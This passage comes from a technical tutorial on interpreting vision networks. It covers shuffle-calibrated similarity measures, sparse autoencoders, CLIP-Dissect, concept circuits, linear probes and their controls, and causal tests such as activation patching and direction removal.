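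$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{N-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}K)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)}$$

where $K$ is a layer's centred similarity matrix and PR, the *participation ratio*, is roughly the number of linear directions over which the variance is spread. With 1,024 images and a ratio of 100 in both layers, the chance level is about 0.10. With a ratio of 300 it is 0.29. Two sets of 1,024 purely random vectors with 1,024 units each would have a CKA of about 0.5. The chance level of neighbourhood overlap, k/(N − 1), doesn't depend on width at all.

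The other is the search over layers. If one model has 24 layers and the other 32, the reported score is the highest of 768 scores, one for each pair of layers. The highest of many chance values exceeds their average, and Gröger and colleagues show that the excess can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs. A deeper model can therefore score higher only because the search covers more layers.

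### Calibrating a score by shuffling the pairs

Both effects also occur when the pairing is random, so one can measure them by shuffling. The procedure of Gröger and colleagues works for any similarity score:

1. Fix the whole analysis in advance, including k, the preprocessing and the rule for summarising the layers, such as taking the maximum. Choose a significance level α, usually 0.05, and a number of shuffles R, at least 200.
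2. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the correct pairing, and summarise them. This is the observed score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Put the items of one model in random order, using the same order for all its layers. Recompute every pair of layers and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are R shuffled scores.
5. Sort the R shuffled scores together with the observed one. The threshold $\tau$ is the score in position $(1-\alpha)(R+1)$, rounded up and counting from the lowest. With R = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201.
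6. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement remains 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

7. Compute the p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$, divided by R + 1. If there are many pairs of models, correct for the number of tests.

For example, calibration reduces an observed CKA of 0.60 to 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 when the threshold is 0.50, but only reduces an overlap of 0.135 to 0.117 when the threshold is 0.02.

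Every shuffle has to include taking the maximum over pairs of layers, because calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result. The shuffles take little compute because they reorder only the labels and leave the distances within each model unchanged. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 52 milliseconds per pair of layers for neighbourhood overlap.

The p-value is valid only if any item could have been paired with any other. If the items come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffles have to preserve the groups. Low values of information imbalance mean agreement, so to calibrate it one can use $1-\Delta$ as the score. For 1,000 pairs at a single layer, chance variation in $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the value of 0.65 for iGPT is far from chance.

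Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original test with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
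| Neighbourhood overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, but the increase in *global* similarity with capability largely disappeared. Gaussian CKA with a narrow kernel, which compares the distances between close neighbours, showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

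### Larger comparison sets

The surviving result still rested on 1,024 pairs. In such a small set, two models may agree on a neighbour only because the set contains few other close matches. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a large set, the vision model can find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car, so the two choose different items even though both choices are sensible.

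Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger sets. With k = 10, the overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among the 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a million. Two language models, or two vision models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large sets.

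Better language models also no longer had clearly higher overlaps when k was 10 and the set had a million items. When k was 1% of the set, roughly as in the original test, the overlap stayed stable and better language models again had higher overlaps. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share a coarse arrangement of the world but not a fine one.

They also extended the original test on 1,024 pairs to 55 language models, including recent ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models didn't follow the line fitted to the older ones, and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

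To locate the disagreement, they gave ImageNet's validation images long machine-written captions and compared how vision and language models rank all the distances between items. Vision and language models agreed 51–58% as much as two vision models did overall, and 77–85% as much within single classes. This counts somewhat against the idea that the models differ mainly in fine detail, since the differences within a class are the fine ones. Longer captions raised the agreement, but only up to 100–250 words, so a lack of description doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

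### How later papers read these results

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues questioned both conclusions. They point out that if k stays at 10 while the set grows, the tenth neighbour gets closer, so the overlap measures agreement at a finer scale and some decline is normal. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Pairs of vision models kept roughly 40% of their overlap, and copies of one language model trained from different random starts kept nearly all of theirs. These results support Koepke and colleagues' finding that models of different kinds disagree more about fine detail, but the change in scale also means that a low overlap in a huge set doesn't contradict a higher one in a small set.

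They argue that the calibration itself can cause the loss of the trend in CKA. When the score is a maximum over layers, the layers with the highest participation ratio determine the threshold, even if the observed maximum comes from other layers. If that ratio grows faster with model size than the score does, calibration can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although the test included only three sizes, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

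Preprocessing can have an even larger effect. The original protocol clips extreme activations before scaling every vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the trend in the BLOOMZ family at middle depth reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbourhood overlap. So width affects neighbourhood overlap less than CKA, but the outlier channels described earlier can still distort both.

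In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. Neighbourhood overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They therefore tested a global measure that ignores distances, the number of links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees. After calibration, this number also rose with capability across the 204 pairs. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement fell sharply and the trend flattened, both for the trees and for ordinary neighbours. They conclude that the result depends on whether a measure uses distances, not on whether it is local.

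The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks, though. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared links. Comparing the trees therefore mostly repeats the measure of neighbourhood overlap with k = 1.

Much of this dispute concerns comparisons between models of different sizes. It affects a search for semantic layers within one network less, because N and k stay fixed and the chance levels of information imbalance and neighbourhood overlap are the same at every layer. The chance level of CKA, however, varies across layers with the participation ratio, so a curve of CKA against depth needs calibration at each layer.

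### What agreement says about the world

If two models agree about which scenes are alike, the agreement could come from the world, since boats are found on water, or from the training data. People photograph boats on water more often than in sheds, and write captions accordingly, so image models and text models both learn the habits of the people who made the data. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement unsurprising because the training data for both kinds of model come from overlapping parts of the internet. Shuffling can't separate the two explanations, because it destroys agreement from either source.

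*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore separates a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from a strong one, that they recover the structure of reality itself. The paper argues that the hypothesis has not met the criteria for the strong claim. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that different embeddings share structure, but calls it unmotivated to infer an underlying reality from this.

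If the last layer of DINOv2 and a language model agree on the neighbours of a photograph, the layer must carry information about what the photograph and its caption have in common. That is enough for finding semantic layers. To show that the information is true of the scene, researchers need facts that don't come from another model or from people's descriptions, such as the known settings of a renderer. Training the two models on data from unrelated sources would also help, because it would make the shared habits of photographers and writers a less likely explanation for any agreement.

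Low similarity scores are hard to interpret too, because they can come from how two models were trained even if both carry the same facts. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear autoencoders on the same task from different random starts. Such networks can compute identical outputs from representations that are stretched differently. With unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, none of 500 pairs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA, but pairs trained with such a penalty reliably agreed.

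## Naming features without pixel masks

Matched captions can show which layers carry meaning, but not which units or directions within a layer do. Researchers have two main ways to name these units and directions without pixel masks. They can use a model trained on images and text to match words to the images that activate a unit most strongly. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder to find new directions in the layer, and name each one from the images that activate it.

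### Matching a unit to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced the matching approach. It relies on CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors, with similar vectors for a photograph and a description that fits it. The user supplies a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English.

1. For every image and every word, take the dot product of their CLIP vectors.
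2. Run the images through the network under study and average the unit's map over its positions, which gives one activation per image.
3. Compare these activations with each word's dot products, and name the unit after the best match.

The measure used in the third step matters a lot. The best of the four that Oikarinen and Weng tried scores word $t$ as

$$\sum_i \log\!\bigl(1+w_i\,[\,p(t\,|\,x_i)-1\,]\bigr)-\log p(t)$$

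where $p(t\,|\,x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP gives the word for image $x_i$. The weight $w_i$ falls from 0.998 for the unit's strongest image to 0.97 for its hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. An image with weight 0 adds nothing to the sum, and one with weight 1 would add $\log p(t\,|\,x_i)$, so a word scores well if it fits nearly all of the hundred images. The last term penalises words that fit the strongest images of many units in the layer.

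Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output layer of a ResNet-50, where every unit has a known class. With the class names as the word list, it named 95.0% of the units correctly, compared with 15.9% when the third step used plain cosine similarity. On a network trained on scenes, it correctly named 58% of the output units that Broden has a word for, while Network Dissection, which also used the pixel labels, correctly named 44%. The method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, whereas Network Dissection took over four hours.

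Hidden units are harder to name because training doesn't assign each one a single meaning. Raters who saw the ten images that activated a hidden unit most strongly scored its name 3.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.61 for random words.

The method's main weakness is that it averages over positions, which discards where the unit is active, so the name can describe something else in the same photographs. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, the method gave the name "zebra" to a unit that probably responds to stripes. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) gives the example of a licence-plate feature that ends up named "car". Its remedy is to compare activations with words patch by patch, using a version of CLIP that gives each position its own vector.

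### Learning a set of features

Since concepts and single units often don't match one to one, a sparse autoencoder looks for better directions to name. It encodes a layer's vector $x$ as a longer list of numbers $z$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=Dz+c$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $D$ is a *feature*, a direction in the layer, and the corresponding entry of $z$ is the feature's activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective, averaged over all the training vectors, as

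$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the activations. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ and leaves the vision network unchanged. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the K largest activations instead of penalising their sum.

*Sparse* means that each vector activates only a few features, though different vectors may activate different ones. There are usually more features than units, so many combinations of features can rebuild the same vector, and training favours the one with the lowest penalty. Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (3, 4) from the first two features with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7, or from the third alone with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5. Training therefore favours the third feature, whether or not it means anything to a person.

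To name a feature, researchers look at the images that activate it most strongly. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the vectors of single patches, so it also shows where in the image a feature is active. *ConceptScope* (2025) automates the naming by extracting masks for the images that most activate a feature and generating a description. Benou and Riklin Raviv apply their patch-by-patch version of CLIP-Dissect to features instead of units.

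They also link features of whole images to features of patches by training a sparse matrix to predict the whole-image features from the patch features. For 11 kinds of object with annotated parts, such as birds with heads and wings, the links matched the true part-whole relations with an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for counting which features occur together.

### Features and clusters

A photo of a red bus in snow can activate one feature for buses, one for red and one for snow, but a cluster analysis has to put the photo in a single group. If images varied in 20 independent yes-or-no properties, 20 features could describe them all, while clustering would need a group for each of the 1,048,576 combinations. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that some features group images of one class, while others group images from several classes that share a visual concept.

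A property that varies smoothly from image to image can also be a feature without producing any density peaks, so features might describe the middle layers of iGPT better than clusters do.

But a feature is a straight direction, while a cluster can follow a curved surface. A sparse autoencoder also has no equivalent of the merging test for density peaks. It returns as many features as the user requests, so users need other evidence that a feature is real.

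### Object dimensions shared by 162 models

One kind of evidence is that the same feature appears in many networks. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for such features in 162 vision models without using sparse autoencoders. They took 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and computed the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair in each model's last hidden layer. They then approximated the similarities with 50 dimensions:

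$$S_{ij}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{50}w_{ir}\,w_{jr},\qquad w_{ir}\ge 0$$

The loading $w_{ir}$ is the strength of dimension $r$ in image $i$. An image can load on several dimensions, so the dimensions behave like features rather than clusters. Each dimension is a list of loadings for the same images, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly.

Mahner and colleagues paired each dimension with a counterpart in every other model. A dimension's *universality* is its average squared cosine similarity to these counterparts, corrected for chance by shuffling the images. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate runs of the method on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across models.

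People then looked at the 64 strongest images for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal, 80% grouped images by meaning or by both meaning and appearance. Models with higher average universality also better predicted activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects (r = 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (r = 0.76).

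Removing a universal dimension worsened the approximation of a model's similarities no more than removing a model-specific one did, so universal dimensions aren't necessarily the main content of a layer. Much of what determines the distances in a layer may have no simple name.

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. They found no significant effect of architecture, model size or accuracy. But among 23 networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. The conclusion therefore holds best for models already trained on broad collections of images. The photographs also mostly show everyday objects, which favours dimensions that distinguish such objects.

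### Concept circuits

Sparse autoencoders describe one layer at a time. To follow concepts from layer to layer, Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used *cross-layer transcoders*. These imitate the fully connected part of each transformer block, called the MLP. If $x^l$ is the input to the MLP in block $l$, the transcoder computes sparse features $z^l$ from it, and predicts the MLP's output from the features of that block and all earlier ones:

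$$z^l=\phi(W^l_{\mathrm{enc}}x^l),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{l'\le l}W^{l'\to l}_{\mathrm{dec}}z^{l'}$$

Here $\phi$ is a function that keeps few features active. An earlier feature adds a direction to the layers between it and a later feature. The weight of the link between the two features depends on how well this direction matches the one that activates the later feature. Chen and colleagues multiply this weight by the fraction of the data in which both features are active. The result is a graph called a *concept circuit*, in which a path might run from fur texture to four-legged animal to dog.

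To test the graphs, they took 50 ImageNet classes and found the ten earlier features with the strongest links in each class's circuit. They replaced the activations of these features with their averages and measured the network's accuracy:

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random features | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Strongest by weight and joint activity | 22% | 62% | 44% |
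| Strongest by weight alone | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Strongest by joint activity alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |

The circuits clearly pick out features that are important in CLIP and the supervised model. The effect is smaller in DINO. Replacing random features changed CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so small differences in the table may be noise.

The links that work best depend on both the transcoder's weights and how often features are active together, and links based on the weights alone do much worse. Chen and colleagues describe the circuits as independent of the input because the weights are fixed after training, but how often features are active together varies with the choice of images.

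"World knowledge" is their name for the concepts and links in a circuit, and doesn't imply that the links are true. Some of the links they highlight are *spurious*. For example, the supervised model relies on graffiti to recognise freight cars and on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds. Circuits can help remove these links. In a data set where waterbirds usually appear on water, replacing the background features raised a CLIP classifier's accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, while its accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with an ordinary sparse autoencoder reached only 53% for waterbirds on land.

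Transcoders imitate only the MLPs, so circuits built from them reflect attention indirectly, and people still have to interpret each feature. Transcoders also imitate the MLPs imperfectly. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026), transcoders for two versions of CLIP explained 85–95% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, averaged over layers, so any circuit built on them leaves out part of the MLPs' computation.

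### How interpretable the features are

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether a description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. They trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on patch vectors from three vision models and three image sets, giving 27 combinations. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model then described a feature using the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated it. It used this description to predict the feature's activations in ten other images, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

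| Autoencoder | Features active per patch | Variance explained | Mean score over nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty | About 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | About 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, which adds features one at a time | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

No combination scored above 0.43, although all of them rebuilt the vectors well. Other common measures, such as the similarity among the images that activate a feature most, didn't correlate strongly with this score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure computed without human labels can verify that features are interpretable.

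That conclusion has stronger support than a general verdict on sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with half its features active is not very sparse, so its low score is weak evidence about sparser ones. A low score may also come from the captions instead of the feature, because captions of small squares lose information. In a study with 16 people, scores based on their predictions correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the study used only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

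### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, made from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three types found only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The autoencoders found mainly the most common directions, so a concept missing from an autoencoder's features may still be present in the layer.

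One experiment on language models compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, training could change each feature's direction only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder, and its features worked about equally well for editing the model's answers.

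This version is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. By comparison, two unrelated directions in the language model's layer of 2,304 units typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Completely frozen directions are a cleaner control. They explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, but their features identified concepts nearly as well as trained ones. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance.

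For vision, Korznikov and colleagues give only side-by-side examples from CLIP, without scores. The doubt probably applies to vision in part, because if a layer already places similar images together, the images with the largest values along almost any direction will tend to look alike. Similar top images are therefore weak evidence that training found a special direction.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria et al., 2026) treats features only as candidates, which may split or differ between runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) examines this by training autoencoders from different random starts and checking whether they divide the same input in the same way.

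### Agreement with human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, partly address the problem raised by the random baselines. They used photographs of birds with annotated attributes, such as a striped belly, and of everyday scenes with annotated objects. For each concept, they looked for up to three features that together were active on images with the concept and inactive on the others. They then used an image generator to change one attribute or remove one object in a photograph, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected.

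Trained autoencoders did clearly better than untrained ones on both tests. In the editing test, untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero. So the trained features correspond to concepts that people recognise, beyond what chance would produce. But Klotz and colleagues compared them with untrained autoencoders, which are easier to beat than partly frozen ones. Running the partly frozen autoencoders through the editing test would answer the doubt more directly.

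All the autoencoders scored well below linear classifiers trained on the same vectors to recognise each concept. The layers therefore contain information about the annotated concepts that the features don't isolate. More features didn't reliably help. On the birds, TopK autoencoders matched the annotations better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate numbers of features. They also note that the results depend on the annotations, so a feature for something nobody annotated counts as a failure.

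### Choosing between features, clusters and masks

| Question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What might this unit respond to? | Matching to words, as in CLIP-Dissect | The name may describe the surroundings |
| Which properties of one image does the layer represent? | Sparse autoencoder | Features may be arbitrary or incomplete |
| Into which groups does the layer sort the images? | Density peaks | Overlapping or gradual properties form no groups |
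| Does this unit respond to the aircraft or the runway? | Pixel masks | The concept must be on the list |

Features are the best choice for exploring a layer when nobody knows which concepts to look for, especially if those concepts can occur together. Clusters are better for tracking how a network separates classes across layers, because their number and contents can change from layer to layer without training a new autoencoder for each one.

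Masks are still useful for checking whether a name obtained without them fits the right part of the image. For this reason, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) evaluates features on images with a label for every pixel. A practical compromise is to let an autoencoder or CLIP suggest the names, then draw masks only for the few concepts that a conclusion depends on.

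## Checking the findings with trained classifiers and interventions

Clusters and features describe how a layer arranges images. Researchers can check such a description by training a classifier to recover a fact from the layer's activations, or by changing those activations and measuring how the network's outputs change.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a separate linear classifier, or *linear probe*, to each layer of a finished network. The network stays frozen. From a representation $h$, the probe computes a probability for each class:

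$$f(h)=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Training adjusts only the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' error on validation images fell from 94% after the first of 16 blocks to 31% after the last. Deeper layers hold information about the image in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. They don't contain more of it, since each block receives only the previous block's output. The number of units doesn't explain the fall. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over its positions, which left one number per channel, or between 256 and 2,048 per image. The error stayed at about 76% when the channels doubled from 512 to 1,024, then fell to 51% over the next five blocks, which all had 1,024 channels.

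### Controls for a probe

A probe's accuracy on its own training images can be meaningless. A linear classifier with P weights per class can fit any labels on up to P + 1 images, unless their vectors line up in some special way. Layer 151 of ResNet152 has 100,352 activations when flattened, so a probe could memorise arbitrary labels for 75,000 images. Accuracy therefore has to be measured on held-out images, which the probe did not train on.

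Another control is to train a probe on random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced this method for language models, giving each word a random label that the probe could only memorise. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For images, one could assign each ImageNet class at random to group A or group B and train a probe to tell the groups apart.

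*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task with random labels is a poor comparison for a real task, because the best model for it is a pure memoriser. Image classifiers have a related problem. Suppose an output layer has one unit per class, which is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others. A probe can then recover any grouping of classes by adding up the right units. It would score 100% both on animals versus artefacts and on random groups, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be zero even though the layer separates animals from artefacts perfectly. Testing the probe on classes left out of its training, such as 60 of 300, avoids this because memorising the training classes doesn't help.

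The third control is an untrained copy of the network. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used artificial images that combined different shapes, textures and colours. A linear classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the colour perfectly. On images of large letters made up of small ones, linear classifiers identified both the large and the small letters with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%.

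Training the network to recognise one feature made that feature easier to recover, unless it could already be recovered perfectly. The other features became harder to recover, though accuracy stayed above chance. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet relied more on colour, and shape became harder to recover from two of its layers than before training. So a trained network can score below the untrained baseline even on a feature that would have helped with its task.

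### A line through an even cloud

If dots evenly cover a square sheet of paper, and those in the left half represent dogs and those in the right half represent cars, density-peak clustering finds only one cluster, because it doesn't use the labels and the dots are equally dense everywhere. A probe trained on some of the labelled dots places a vertical line down the middle and classifies nearly all the others correctly.

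Clustering can also succeed where a linear classifier fails. Suppose the dots form four equal clumps at the corners, with dogs at the top left and bottom right and cars at the other two corners. Clustering finds four pure groups, but no straight line classifies more than 75% of the dots correctly. This is less likely in a layer with a thousand units, because a flat boundary in so many dimensions can usually divide a few clumps into any two groups.

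Doimo compared the two methods on ResNet152 and a vision transformer, training each probe on 75,000 of the usual 90,000 images and testing it on 15,000. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth in both networks.

| Network and division | Probe accuracy levels off | Clusters start to match the division |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, animals and artefacts | About layer 124 | About layer 124 |
| ResNet152, 300 classes | After layer 151 | About layer 145 |
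| Vision transformer, animals and artefacts | About block 11 of 24 | Block 7 |
| Vision transformer, 300 classes | About block 18 | Block 13 |

The thesis lists the last two cluster values in the opposite order, but its statement that the clusters start to match before the probe levels off is true only in the order given here. Layer 124 also conflicts with the thesis's main cluster analysis, where the animal and artefact peaks appear at layer 97. The comparison may have covered fewer layers, or the match at layer 97 may have been too weak to show.

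The 15,000 test images were new to the probe but not to ResNet152, which probably raised the probe's accuracy in the late layers.

Once its accuracy has levelled off, the probe for animals and artefacts can't distinguish a layer with two large groups from one with hundreds of small ones. Clustering can, so it shows where the broad division is clearest, but it doesn't show the gradual improvement before the groups separate. The probe needs labels from the start, so it can only test the division they describe. Clustering needs labels only to interpret the groups afterwards, so it can reveal a division nobody had thought of.

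### Information that a network doesn't use

Neither method shows that later layers use what it finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore treats probe accuracy as correlational evidence.

Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrated the difference in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes, which it did without error. They then used *activation patching*, which copies activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another and lets the later layers continue. One image had two objects, and the other was the same image with one removed.

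In the middle layers, copying the token of the object that appeared in both images changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the total count from such tokens only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could recover the count from the class token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers.

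The network's design explains part of this. The answer comes from the class token, so the object tokens can't affect the answer after the last attention step. In the middle layers, attention is probably still adding information to the class token, which could undo the effect of copying the class token there. The poor probe results in the middle layers are less certain, because each token has 768 numbers and the data set had only about 750 training images. More data might have given better probes.

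### Removing a direction or a subspace

To test whether a network uses a particular direction in a layer, one can remove it while the network is running. If $w$ is a direction of length 1, the altered representation is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

If $w$ is the axis of a single unit, this sets the unit to zero, as in the earlier test of the units for ski resorts. To remove a subspace, one removes several directions at right angles to each other.

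In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked for the subspace that carries depth, the distance from the camera to each part of an indoor scene. They trained a linear probe on patch tokens from four layers of each model, then used a singular value decomposition of the probe's weights to rank directions by how strongly the probe responds to them. They kept only the top k directions and ran the same frozen probe again.

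Each score below is the fraction of depth estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The decoder in the last column can combine information from different patches, which the linear probe can't.

| Model | Linear probe | Decoder that combines patches |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.916 | 0.948 |
| iBOT | 0.820 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.603 | 0.702 |

With 32 directions, MAE kept more than 98% of its linear score, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. Keeping random directions instead, or everything except the top ones, gave scores below 0.18. The top 16 directions were similar across three training runs of the probe, so they aren't just a result of its starting values. In DINOv2, probes on single layers did best at layer 18 for the orientation of surfaces, layer 21 for depth and layer 24 for object categories. A study of only the last layer would therefore underestimate what the model represents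 about the shape of a scene.

These results show that the probe relies on few directions. They don't show that the rest of the layer lacks information about depth, because the frozen probe can't use information in directions it gives little weight. They also don't show that the vision model uses the subspace, because Zhou and colleagues measured the probe's output, not the model's.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) has the same limitation. Removing a depth probe's direction raised the error by 49–165%, compared with less than 1% for a random direction. The error rose smoothly as more of the probe's direction was removed, but a linear probe's output always changes smoothly when one removes part of the direction it reads, whether or not the network uses that direction. The smooth rise is therefore not evidence against circularity, although the paper argues that it is.

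Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, proposes checking the removal by training a new probe afterward. Suppose a layer stores a fact $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the first probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe then fails, but a new one recovers $y$ perfectly from the second number.

Jiang found the same thing in small sequence models, such as one that tracks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. New probes regained essentially all of the original accuracy in nearly every case. In one task, removing the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by almost a third, although the information was still there. A large drop therefore shows that the model depends on that direction, but it doesn't show that the information is gone.

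The better test is to remove a direction, train a new probe, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang then removed all these directions from the running model. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with under 3% for random subspaces of the same size. This comparison is necessary because removing many directions damages a model regardless of what they encode. In one of the two models, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy on one task by only 0.02%. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so the model may still encode the fact nonlinearly.

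In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. On DINOv2 it was 90.2% accurate, compared with 72.6% for always answering no. They then took the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses and shuffled it among the image's patches. The model's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, and the score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, even with a retrained output stage.

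This is better evidence that the network uses the information than a change in the probe's output, but shuffling may also disturb other information in the same subspace. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between this information and performance on other tasks. Shuffling a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from general damage.

### Auditing a claim about layer 97

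Doimo found animal and artefact density peaks in layer 97 of ResNet152, which suggest that the layer encodes the difference between the two. But the layer number is uncertain, because the comparison with probes points to layer 124. The first step in checking this is to repeat the clustering on several layers around 97, with different values of Z and random halves of the images. An untrained copy of the network needs the same analysis, because it has density peaks too.

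Next, a probe can test whether the difference is present. It should use the same flattened vectors as the clustering and be tested on held-out classes. It has to beat always answering "artefact", which would be right about 55% of the time, and the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw pixels.

#### Colour and other image statistics

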